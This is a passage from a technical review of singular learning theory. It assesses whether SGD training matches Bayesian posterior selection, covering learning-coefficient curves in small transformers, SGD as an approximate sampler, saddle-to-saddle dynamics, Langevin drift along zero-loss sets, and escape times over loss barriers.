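These curves connect complexity to structure more closely than a curve for the whole network can. Hoogland and colleagues had identified previous-token and induction heads in this architecture from their attention patterns, without using the learning coefficient. Seeing the same separation in the heads' complexity therefore checks that classification by a different method. This agreement doesn't show that a head's complexity causes it to take on its role, since acquiring a new function would probably change the head's complexity.

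The λ values for separate heads do not add up to the value for the network. In the model *y* = *abx* with a correct product of 1, λ is 1/2 when only *a* can vary and 1/2 when only *b* can vary. It is also 1/2 when both can vary, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Holding the rest of the network fixed removes this compensation between heads. Conversely, if *a* and *b* are both zero and the correct product is zero, each has λ = 0 on its own, while the whole model has λ = 1/2.

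Restricting the data to one kind of text, such as computer code, can also distort the estimate. A network trained on a mixture of texts is usually not at a minimum of the loss on that kind alone, so the slope of that loss affects the estimate, as it does in the middle of training.

### What the match between curves and structures establishes

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the complete training curve, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour that coincided with them. They did not predict any transitions in advance. In the language model, they looked mostly for familiar structures, such as the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had found in the same architecture.

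They present the method as an alternative to measures like those of Nanda and colleagues, which require someone to understand the mechanism first. The complexity curve flags a change without that understanding, but someone still has to find out what changed, and a search that starts from known mechanisms is likely to find those. A language model also changes in many ways within any few thousand steps, so some measure would probably move during almost any interval. The search found nothing in two of the ten stages.

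*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports calls for the field to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. The repeated runs partly address reproducibility, but they compare curves of loss and complexity, and the detailed account of what the network learned comes from one run in each setting. To make a claim that could be proved wrong, researchers could fix the smoothing and the tolerance on one training run, then use the complexity curve of a new run to state when induction heads form before examining that run's attention patterns. Forecasting the transition from the early part of the curve would be a stronger test.

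Hoogland and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary, describe the two networks as case studies, and leave the question of cause to future work.

The comparison with Bayesian learning also depends on replacing sample size with training time. This substitution is more natural here than in the toy model of superposition, where the training set stayed fixed, because both transformers received new examples at every step. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland described the approach as modelling SGD by an idealised Bayesian process and then checking whether its predictions hold in networks trained with SGD. He acknowledged that this leaves a gap between the two.

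Even so, the timing of the stages does not fit a Bayesian account. By step 900, at the end of the bigram stage, the language model had seen about 92 million tokens. Its loss at step 6,500 was 1.22 lower per token, which would reduce total loss over those 92 million tokens by 112 million. Since λ can't exceed *d*/2, the complexity penalty on the later network is at most 1.7 million × log(92 million), or about 31 million. A Bayesian posterior would therefore already have favored the later network at step 900.

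A posterior based on the text seen by step 900 would therefore already favour the later network by a wide margin, unless the constant terms were about 80 million. The formula is only a rough guide at this scale, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the data already justified a more complex solution, and that the network stayed at bigrams for 900 steps because gradient descent needed that long to find something better.

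## Does gradient descent end up where the posterior puts its weight?

Gradient descent lagged far behind a Bayesian learner at the bigram stage, but it could still end up in the same place. Watanabe's theorem describes only the posterior, so checking this requires comparing the share of runs that end in each region with that region's posterior probability.

### Where the theorem stops applying

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* points out that the theorem describes a growing sample, whereas SGD usually trains on a fixed one. The posterior for a fixed sample doesn't change during training, so a transition partway through is not a Bayesian phase transition, even if it looks like one.

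The noise in SGD also differs from the noise in Langevin dynamics, which samples the posterior because its noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction. SGD's noise comes from differences between the gradients of single examples, which vary with position and direction. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the two would coincide if the covariance of the gradients did not change with position and were proportional to the identity matrix. Networks can violate this condition badly. With squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on every example, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops, whatever the learning coefficient at that point. A Langevin sampler would keep moving along the surface of exact solutions.

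Theories that replace SGD with a continuous process also leave out the effect of the step size. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, one step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − η*h*, so SGD moves away whenever *h* exceeds 2/η. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters that include this instability, which the usual stochastic differential equations lack. Their equations fail when the distribution of parameters becomes strongly non-Gaussian. For the loss (*ab* − 1)² and a step size of 0.02, the curvature limit is 100. SGD can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 4, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 200, even though the learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points.

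Training also stops long before its result could become independent of the starting point. Even the sampler that Chen and colleagues used on an 18-parameter network stayed near its starting points with 4,000 examples, and a large network has far more regions to visit.

Weight decay changes which posterior gradient descent should be compared with. Researchers usually add the penalty to the average loss, which the posterior multiplies by the number of examples, *n*. A penalty of fixed strength therefore corresponds to a Gaussian prior that narrows as *n* grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats it as a prior of fixed width, although the paper's own formula adds the penalty to the average loss. Suppose two solutions have equal loss, the penalty is 0.001 times the squared length of the parameter vector, and the squared lengths are 100 and 110. With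 10,000 examples, the penalty adds 100 more to the free energy of the longer solution. A learning coefficient lower by 5 would reduce that solution's free energy by only about 46.

### SGD as a sampler near one minimum

Despite these differences, SGD with a constant step size behaves like a posterior sampler in one well-understood case. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, observed that it first moves toward a minimum and then bounces around it with a stable long-run distribution. They asked how close this distribution is to the posterior.

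In one dimension, suppose that the loss rises as ½*hw*² from its minimum and that the gradients of single examples have variance *c*. With batches of *S* examples, the pull towards the minimum and the noise balance when the parameter has variance η*c*/(2*Sh*). The posterior has variance 1/(*nh*) there. The ratio of the two is

$$T = \frac{\eta\, n\, c}{2S}.$$

Statisticians call *T* a temperature. The distribution of SGD is a tempered posterior, in which the total training loss is weighted by 1/*T* relative to the ordinary posterior. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles *T*. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also raises *T* but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and *c* = 1, a learning rate of 0.02 gives *T* = 1, the ordinary posterior.

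A real network uses one learning rate for many directions. Mandt and colleagues derived the rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, which depends on the average of *c* over all directions. With two directions, where *c* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the best learning rate is about 0.04. This gives a temperature of 1.98 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second, so SGD spreads too widely in the first and hardly at all in the second.

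They also proved that multiplying each step by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance makes SGD sample exactly from the posterior. But that matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for Hoogland and colleagues' 3.4-million-parameter language model it would have about 11 trillion entries. A diagonal version is practical to compute, and adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp resemble it. However, these optimisers divide by roughly the square root of the noise variance instead of the variance itself, so they sample neither the posterior nor the distribution that plain SGD samples.

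The result depends on four assumptions: the gradient noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant near the minimum, the steps are small, and the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. Mandt and colleagues' predicted covariance closely matched their measurements in a linear regression on wine-quality data. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, often violated the assumptions about noise and loss.

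The fourth assumption matters most for singular learning theory because it excludes singular models. If every direction has positive curvature, λ is *d*/2 at every minimum, so differences in λ cannot affect which minimum SGD finds. In a flat direction, *h* is zero, and the variance η*c*/(2*Sh*) is infinite if there is any noise in that direction. Mandt and colleagues' result also describes only the spread of SGD around a single minimum, not how often SGD reaches that minimum.

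### Counting where a million runs end

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured that frequency directly by comparing functions instead of parameter settings. They trained networks on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and recorded each network's answers on 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if all 100 answers agreed. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions, and a large network can express all of them while fitting the training images.

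They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units from a million random starts. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

For the Bayesian side, they wanted the probability that random weights produce each function, given that the weights fit the training set. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so they used the known result that a random network's outputs approach a Gaussian process, a tractable distribution over functions, as its layers become infinitely wide. They took a million samples from the posterior of that process.

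The two sets of samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For the most probable functions, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. By comparison, the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both sets. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the Bayesian samples got 1.61% wrong.

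The agreement held for Adam, Adagrad and two other variants of SGD, as well as for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews. The two probabilities agreed more closely as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main bias towards functions that generalise is already present in the untrained network, and that SGD adds only second-order corrections.

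They also report exceptions:

- The neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent on infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up 34% of the SGD probability. They suspect the tiny steps but had not confirmed it.
- Changing the batch size altered the probabilities under Adam, although a matching change in the learning rate could compensate.
- With the log loss, the agreement was looser. They attribute this to the cruder approximation that the Bayesian calculation then required.
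- Earlier work that sampled finite-width networks by Monte Carlo, without the Gaussian process, had found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks.

The experiment is the strongest evidence that SGD and a Bayesian learner often reach the same functions, but it has limited bearing on the learning coefficient. Every function in the comparison had zero training error, so the experiment could not show SGD trading accuracy against complexity. It also measured only each function's prior probability, not learning coefficients.

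The close match may also be easier to achieve than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent. If so, two methods that agree on how likely each image is to be misclassified will also agree on the probability of most whole functions. The researchers could not test functions with many errors, because neither method produces them. They also had to keep the test set small, since doubling it roughly squares the number of runs required.

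Modular addition would be a harder case, because a network can memorise the training data long before it learns the general solution. An experiment that stops at zero training error would record only the memorising solution.

### Training as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to extend the work of Mandt and colleagues to singular models. They start from the observation that, late in training, the distance SGD covers grows more slowly than the square root of time, which is the rate for ordinary diffusion.

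Water seeping through soil behaves in the same way, because the pores have dead ends and narrow necks. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model, the pores are the parameter settings with low loss, and λ determines how their volume shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. A second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the pores. A formula from the physics of porous media combines the two:

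$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where *R* is the distance travelled after *t* steps. If $d_s$ equals λ, this is ordinary diffusion.

They then derive the long-run distribution of SGD inside a region where λ is roughly constant. It has the form $e^{-L_n(w)/D}$ (with the step size set to 1), where *D* is an effective diffusion coefficient that acts as a temperature:

$$D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

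The number ξ is the length scale over which one averages the fine structure of the loss. Within the region, the distribution is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on λ and on how freely SGD can move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a correction for accessibility. On their reading, SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some places because it cannot reasonably reach the others.

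This local result gives the distribution of SGD within a region but not the probability that a run enters that region, so it does not settle whether training reaches a memorising or a general solution. It also holds only if a steady state exists, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD.

One step of the derivation looks weak. A single temperature requires noise of about the same strength in every direction. The proof shows that the difference between directions becomes small as the step size shrinks or the batch grows. But the noise itself shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio between two directions doesn't change. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, that ratio produced temperatures that differed by a factor of 100.

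Their first set of experiments tested the law for *R*. The power law fitted well for three small language models that continued training on their original data, with exponents of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49. The exponents for three image classifiers were 0.004 or less, which means ten times as many steps would increase the distance by at most 1%. The classifiers' weights barely moved, so the good fit there is weak support for the theory.

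They also checked the prediction that $d_s$ never exceeds λ. But they calculated $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2. The check confirms that the weights spread no faster than ordinary diffusion, but does not test the role of λ. The correlation between λ and the total distance the weights travelled is more relevant. It was strong for SGD with large batches and small steps, but not for Adam.

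The second experiment compared SGD with the posterior directly. The researchers trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points from two interlocking crescents. They discarded runs that did not converge, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and estimated each cluster's posterior probability with SGLD. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the researchers adjusted for temperature with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009 (zero would be a perfect match).

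There are two reasons to discount this agreement. They chose the value of ξ that made the theory fit the observed distribution of SGD solutions. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated λ, so the chains were unlikely to find any region that SGD had missed.

The fitted value of ξ also conflicts with the paper's explanation that a lower λ means a higher *D*, which is true only if ξ is greater than 1. With ξ = 0.5, regions with a lower λ have a lower *D*. For example, if $d_s$ is 21.4 and λ rises from 32 to 40, *D* rises from 2.0 to 3.3 when ξ is 0.5, but falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when ξ is 2. The direction of the correction therefore depends on ξ, which the theory does not determine.

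The solutions SGD found clustered at low estimated λ. However, each estimate came from a single chain of 400 steps with no early steps discarded, and such short chains tend to underestimate λ.

### Learning in steps without any noise

In the toy model of superposition and the small transformers, loss fell while estimated complexity rose, as would happen for a Bayesian learner given more data. Deep linear networks follow the same pattern under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise.

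Levine describes the solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. A linear network is learning a matrix, which one can split into independent components called modes, each with a strength *s*. When the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode learns separately. In a network with two layers, the strength *a* that it has learned so far follows

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

where τ sets the time scale. When *a* is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, so for a long time nothing visible happens. Then *a* rises quickly and levels off at *s*. A strong mode finishes this process before a weak one has visibly started. The loss therefore falls in steps, and on each plateau the network sits near a saddle, where it has learned the strongest modes and none of the others. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

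The table describes a matrix with ten inputs, ten outputs and modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, with τ = 1 and every mode starting at one millionth. It gives the time at which each mode reaches half its full strength. The λ values come from Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, with the function learned so far treated as the true one. Each critical sample size is for the transition from the row above, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each output and ignoring constants.

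| Modes learned | Time | Excess squared error, halved | λ, 10 hidden units | Critical sample size, 10 hidden units | λ, 100 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 37.5 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 40 | 160 | 50 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 42 | 650 | 50 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0 | 44 | 3,200 | 50 |

With ten hidden units, loss falls and complexity rises at every step, and a Bayesian learner would acquire the modes in the same order. Each step has a critical sample size and so satisfies the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. But this training process is deterministic and does not sample from a posterior, so falling loss with rising complexity is not evidence of Bayesian selection.

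The two accounts differ in their timing. Halving the strength of a mode roughly doubles the time gradient flow needs, but roughly quadruples the critical sample size, because the loss saved is proportional to *s*². Raising the starting value from a millionth to a thousandth would roughly halve the waiting times and leave the posterior unchanged, so an experiment that varied the initial weights could distinguish the two accounts.

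Gradient flow and Bayesian learning differ even more clearly in the network with 100 hidden units. Gradient flow learns the three modes in the same steps, but λ is 50 throughout, so a Bayesian learner has no critical sample size at any step, ignoring constants.

Nonlinear networks can also learn in steps. Levine cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that two-layer networks move from saddle to saddle when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. The wait before each step depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once. No comparable proof exists for the networks people use in practice.

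### Opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine posed this comparison as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The goal is to connect Watanabe's theory with gradient descent in the deep linear network, where explicit formulas exist for both.

The first difficulty is that the local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum. At a saddle, some directions lead downhill, so the volume of parameter settings with loss below the saddle's value plus ε does not shrink to zero as ε does. The problem is to find the right substitute, calculate it at each saddle, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss falls.

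Levine suggests one candidate, which counts only nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. But the exponent it gives can never exceed 1. Around a saddle, the settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. At ordinary points of this surface, the layer of settings within ε has a thickness proportional to ε, so its volume cannot shrink faster than ε. In a two-layer linear network, the exponent equals 1 at every saddle (apart from the trivial case of one hidden unit and one mode), so this staircase would be flat until the final minimum.

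Furman and Lau estimated the λ values in the table using a different substitute. This substitute rises in the network with ten hidden units and stays level in the one with 100, so the answer to the problem may depend on the network's width as well as on the definition.

A proof would show that, in at least one solvable model, noise-free gradient descent passes through solutions in order of their Bayesian complexity. That would explain why the theory's measurements track training so well in small networks. But because the result would hold without any sampling, it would not show that SGD samples the posterior, and it would make observed staircases weaker evidence for Bayesian selection in larger networks.

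A refutation would mean that lowering the loss does not by itself force complexity to rise. The increases in complexity that Hoogland and colleagues measured in transformers would need an explanation specific to those networks, and Bayesian selection would be one candidate.

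## How does noisy training move between solutions that fit equally well?

When two solutions have the same training loss, the gradient doesn't lead from one to the other, so only noise can move training between them. How long this takes depends on the parameter settings that lie between them. If both solutions belong to one connected set of equally good settings, noise can move a run from one to the other while its loss stays close to the minimum. If every path between them crosses settings with higher loss, the move depends on a rare series of steps that increase the loss.

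Mathematicians have analysed both cases for Langevin dynamics, whose equation is

$$dw = -\nabla L_n(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dB.$$

Here *B* is Brownian motion and ε is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. Over a long time, the process visits parameter settings *w* with probability proportional to $e^{-L_n(w)/\varepsilon}$, so a temperature of 1/*n* gives the posterior under a flat prior. The results take the lowest training loss as zero and describe what happens as ε shrinks. Their learning coefficients are defined by the training loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's theorem uses the population loss.

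### Drift along a connected set

Martin Larsson, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, begins *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* with a loss in two parameters:

$$L = x_1^{2k_1}\,x_2^{2k_2}.$$

The loss is zero on both coordinate axes. With $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 1$, it is $L = x_1^4x_2^2$. Near the horizontal axis, where $x_2 = 0$, the loss rises as the square of $x_2$, and λ = 1/2. Near the vertical axis, where $x_1 = 0$, it rises as the fourth power of $x_1$, and λ = 1/4.

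If a run starts on the horizontal axis at $x_1 = 1$, the noise makes $x_2$ jitter rapidly around zero while $x_1$ changes slowly. The width of the valley around the axis is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/x_1^2$, so the valley is 100 times wider at $x_1 = 0.1$ than at $x_1 = 1$. The average loss is $\lambda\varepsilon = \varepsilon/2$ everywhere along the valley, by the relation that underlies the SGLD estimator. The slope of the loss in the $x_1$ direction is $4L/x_1$, which averages $2\varepsilon/x_1$. The jitter therefore pulls the run towards the origin even though the valley floor is level, and the pull grows without limit as the run gets closer.

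For general exponents, the pull is $(k_1/k_2)\,\varepsilon/x_1$. A random motion with a pull or push inversely proportional to its distance from the origin is called a Bessel process, and a parameter called its dimension determines what happens at the origin. Larsson finds a dimension of $1 - k_1/k_2$ on the horizontal axis, which is −1 here. A Bessel process with zero or negative dimension stops permanently when it reaches the origin, so the run cannot continue along the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis the dimension is $1 - k_2/k_1 = 1/2$. A process with dimension between 0 and 1 keeps reaching the origin and leaving it, so the run moves up and down the vertical axis forever.

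The trap is the vertical axis, which has the lower learning coefficient and where the parameter with the larger exponent stays at zero. Because the region near this axis has more volume, it holds about $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ times as much long-run probability as the region near the horizontal axis, ignoring constants. That is a factor of 10 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 100 at ε = 10⁻⁸. At any positive temperature the run sometimes returns to the horizontal axis, but it spends a smaller share of its time there as ε falls.

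The exponents can be equal, as in the model *y* = *abx* when the correct value of *ab* is zero. There, λ = 1/2 everywhere on both axes, but the origin has the higher multiplicity, *m* = 2, and the training run stops there, with both weights at zero.

Larsson extends the analysis to any non-negative analytic loss. He groups the points of the zero-loss set by λ and *m*, then studies the integral

$$\int \nabla f\cdot\nabla g\; e^{-L/\varepsilon}\,dw$$

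for pairs of test functions *f* and *g*. This integral, called a Dirichlet form, contains all the information about how the process moves. Multiplied by $\varepsilon^{-\lambda}(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1-m}$, it converges to a similar integral over one group of points, which defines a random motion within that group. The motion can leave its group only by reaching the edge of the region under study or by hitting a group with a lower λ, or with an equal λ and a higher *m*. This suggests that a run passes through ever more singular solutions until it reaches the most singular one that it can get to without leaving the zero-loss set. A solution with a still lower λ in a separate set plays no part.

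Larsson leaves open whether actual Langevin paths converge to the limiting motion, which does not follow from the convergence of the integrals. He also does not prove that the motions within the different groups join into a single process. Absorption at the edge of each group is rigorous only in simple cases such as the two-axis example. Weight decay causes no difficulty, since it only adds a pull towards smaller weights along the set.

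### Flatter points on a smooth set

Larsson's result depends on singular points. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, studied a zero-loss set that has none. They assumed that the set is a smooth surface on which the Hessian has the same rank, *M*, everywhere. The learning coefficient is then *M*/2 at every point, so it cannot influence which solution training moves toward.

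When a network has more parameters than examples, many solutions often fit the data equally well. Li and colleagues point out that if the gradients of the network's outputs on the *n* examples are linearly independent, the parameter settings that fit all *n* exactly form a surface with *n* fewer dimensions than the parameter space. With 10,000 parameters, 1,000 examples and squared error, the training loss then has a learning coefficient λ of 500 everywhere on that surface, whether a setting memorises or generalises. λ can be lower only where the gradients become linearly dependent.

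Training still drifts along the surface, as in the two-axis example. Noise pushes the parameters off the surface and the gradient pulls them back, but the two effects do not quite cancel because the curvature varies from place to place. With learning rate η, each step moves the parameters along the surface by an average of order η². Nothing pushes back in that direction, so the movement becomes substantial after about 1/η² steps, or 10,000 steps at η = 0.01.

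The direction of the drift depends on the noise. With noise of equal strength in every direction, training drifts towards a lower product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, while also moving at random along the surface. Label noise adds a fresh random error to each training target at every step. Its drift lowers the sum of the eigenvalues, and in the limit of small η there is no random motion along the surface. For the loss (*ab* − 1)², both kinds of noise therefore make training drift from the sharply curved solution (10, 0.1) towards the flatter one at (1, 1), although λ is the same at both.

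Equal noise and label noise behave very differently near a singular point. For $L = x_1^4x_2^2$, the curvature across the horizontal axis is $2x_1^4$. Equal noise lowers the logarithm of this curvature, which gives Larsson's pull, proportional to $1/x_1$. Label noise lowers the curvature itself, with a pull proportional to $x_1^3$, which shrinks to zero at the origin. The run still moves towards the origin, where λ is lower, but it keeps slowing down and never arrives. Larsson describes noise of this kind as a case of particular interest that his methods do not cover.

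Li and colleagues also proved that drift along a zero-loss set can improve predictions on new data. Their model is linear in its *d* inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, $u_j^2 - v_j^2$. Only κ of the true coefficients are non-zero. Among the settings that fit the training data exactly, SGD with label noise drifts towards those with a small sum of squared weights, which have few non-zero coefficients. It therefore recovers the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to κ log *d*. With *d* = 10,000 and κ = 5, κ log *d* is about 46. Gradient descent from very large initial weights requires a number proportional to *d*. With the same *d* and κ and 1,000 examples, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

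The label noise matters here, because without it SGD would stop at the first exact fit.

Training can also stay confined to one part of a connected set of solutions. Low-loss paths often link the solutions that different training runs find, yet SGD rarely travels along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the curvature usually rises along the path away from each solution, so the noise pushes training back towards the ends. Suppose the curvature doubles in 100 directions halfway along a perfectly level path. Each direction becomes narrower by a factor of √2, so the volume available to Langevin dynamics falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A run would almost never get from one end to the other, even though there is no loss barrier between them.

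### Escaping over a barrier

When solutions lie in separate sets, a training run has to pass through higher loss to get from one set to another. Each path between the sets has a highest loss, and the barrier height *h* is the lowest of these values over all paths. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the standard estimate for noise of equal strength everywhere, in which the average waiting time before a crossing grows like $e^{h/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the noise strength. The exponential does not depend on the geometry of the solution the run is leaving.

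Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, worked out the missing factor. In their setting, the zero-loss settings form exactly two separate sets, A and B. The loss is analytic, and the parameters live on a torus, where each one wraps around like an angle, which stops the process from escaping to infinity. Every lowest path from A to B crosses a single saddle where the loss falls in one direction and curves upwards in all the others. If τ is the time that a run starting near A takes to reach a small neighbourhood of B, then

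$$\log \mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{h}{\varepsilon} + \left(\lambda - \frac{d}{2}\right)\log\varepsilon + (m-1)\log\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \text{constant},$$

where λ and *m* belong to A and *d* is the number of parameters.

The average escape time is the weight of the settings around A divided by the capacity of the saddle, which measures how readily the process flows over it. The weight is the integral of $e^{-L/\varepsilon}$ over those settings and shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}$. The capacity is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}e^{-h/\varepsilon}$. A solution with a lower λ has more room around it, so the process spends more time there and crosses the saddle less often.

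At temperature ε = 0.01, lowering the learning coefficient λ by 1 multiplies the average escape time by 100, and raising the barrier by 0.05 multiplies it by $e^5$, or about 150. A low learning coefficient therefore makes a solution harder to leave, but a slightly higher barrier can matter more. Lowering λ by 1 has the same effect as raising the barrier by ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 at ε = 0.01 and 0.007 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.001, raising the barrier by 0.05 multiplies the escape time by about 5 × 10²¹, while lowering λ by 1 multiplies it by 1,000.

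With ε = 1/*n*, this resembles the trade-off in the free energy. The right-hand side becomes

$$\left[nh + \frac{d}{2}\log n\right] - \left[\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The first bracket looks like the free energy of a regular solution with loss *h*, and the second is the free energy of A. The formula doesn't include the free energy of B, which matters only when comparing the two directions of travel. Runs cross the same saddle in both directions, so its capacity cancels, and the average time to leave A divided by the average time to leave B equals the ratio of A's weight to B's. If λ is 10 at A and 12 at B, then at ε = 0.01 a run stays about 10,000 times as long in A as in B on each visit, ignoring constants. A posterior with 100 examples favors A by the same odds.

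Wang and Zhu check their formula's conditions in an example with two parameters. A is a circle of zero-loss settings. The loss curves upwards across the circle at all but one point, so λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. B is a single ordinary minimum with λ = 1. The barrier is about 0.74 in both directions. To leading order, the average time to leave A divided by the average time to leave B is $0.80\,\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This gives about 11 at ε = 0.05 and 37 at ε = 0.01, though the logarithm makes the formula become accurate only slowly as ε shrinks.

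The two sets may not contain meaningfully different solutions, because swapping two hidden neurons can move a network from one set to the other without changing its function. Wang and Zhu note that linking the sets to different behaviours requires a separate comparison of what the networks predict or represent.

### Testing escape times in trained networks

The dependence on temperature is the easier part to test, because SGD's effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) tests it on a linear network with three weight matrices and 170 parameters. Weight decay created a barrier between a solution that had learned only the stronger of the task's two features and a better one that had learned both. Ersoy and Wiesner started the network at the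 worse solution and varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005, with batches of 64. The logarithm of the escape time increased linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The fitted barrier was 0.15, but the lowest path between the solutions has a barrier of only about 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the shape of the loss in the other 169 directions. The fitted height also depends on the constant that converts learning rate and batch size into a temperature. If that constant were 1, even a barrier of 0.003 would make the longest escape time about $e^{346}$ times the shortest, so the constant must be far larger. The straight-line fit supports the exponential law, but it cannot determine the barrier height without an independent measurement of the noise. The two solutions also differ in loss, and the experiment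 did not vary λ.

Lakkapragada tried to bring the learning coefficient in. The hypothesis was that the number of steps *r* between an earlier state *i* and a later state *j* follows a law like the one for chemical reaction rates:

$$r \propto \exp\left(\beta_{\text{eff}}\,(F_i - F_j)\right).$$

*F* is the free energy of each state, computed using the estimated local learning coefficient, and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective inverse temperature that depends on the training settings.

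The first test used addition modulo 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on a random 40% of the table, about 1,120 entries. After memorising the training set, 168 of the networks went on to reach 100% accuracy on the remaining entries. For these networks, Lakkapragada plotted the logarithm of the delay against the difference in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards with a low R², which Lakkapragada counted as consistent with the hypothesis. In the toy model of superposition, the direction of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions. The slope was upward when Lakkapragada counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. The transition times formed three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects the detection method partly produced.

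Even the favourable result is hard to interpret. With a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, the formula as printed predicts an upward slope, yet Lakkapragada counted a downward one as support. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that did not generalise in time, and this can distort the fitted line because it removes any networks with very long delays.

Lakkapragada also compared the free energy of the starting solution with that of the final one, whereas the escape time in Wang and Zhu's formula depends on the free-energy difference between the starting solution and the saddle. Two transitions with the same difference between start and finish could have very different barriers, so a weak correlation is little evidence about whether escape times depend on λ. Lakkapragada lists estimating the free-energy barrier as an open problem.

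### What real training breaks

Neither the drift result nor the escape formula carries over directly to ordinary SGD, because both assume noise of equal strength everywhere and SGD's noise varies. Near a solution that fits every example, SGD's noise may be too weak to start it climbing even a low barrier. Li and colleagues allow any pattern of noise, but only near a smooth set and for very small learning rates. They leave Adam and SGD with momentum to future work.

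The analyticity assumption excludes ReLU networks, which Larsson says would need a separate theory. Li and colleagues require only three continuous derivatives, but ReLU networks don't meet that condition either. With the usual log loss, there may also be no set of exactly zero loss to move along, since scaling up the outputs can keep lowering the loss.

Wang and Zhu's formula also requires the saddle to curve in every direction, which is unrealistic for many networks. In a linear network, for example, the rescaling that leaves the function unchanged at a solution also leaves it unchanged at a saddle, so saddles usually come in continuous families. For such saddles, the term (λ − *d*/2) log ε would give implausibly long escape times. With 50,000 parameters, λ = 200 and ε = 0.01, it would multiply the time by 10⁴⁹⁶⁰⁰. Flat directions that the solution and the saddle share would presumably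 cancel, but Wang and Zhu leave degenerate saddles to future work.

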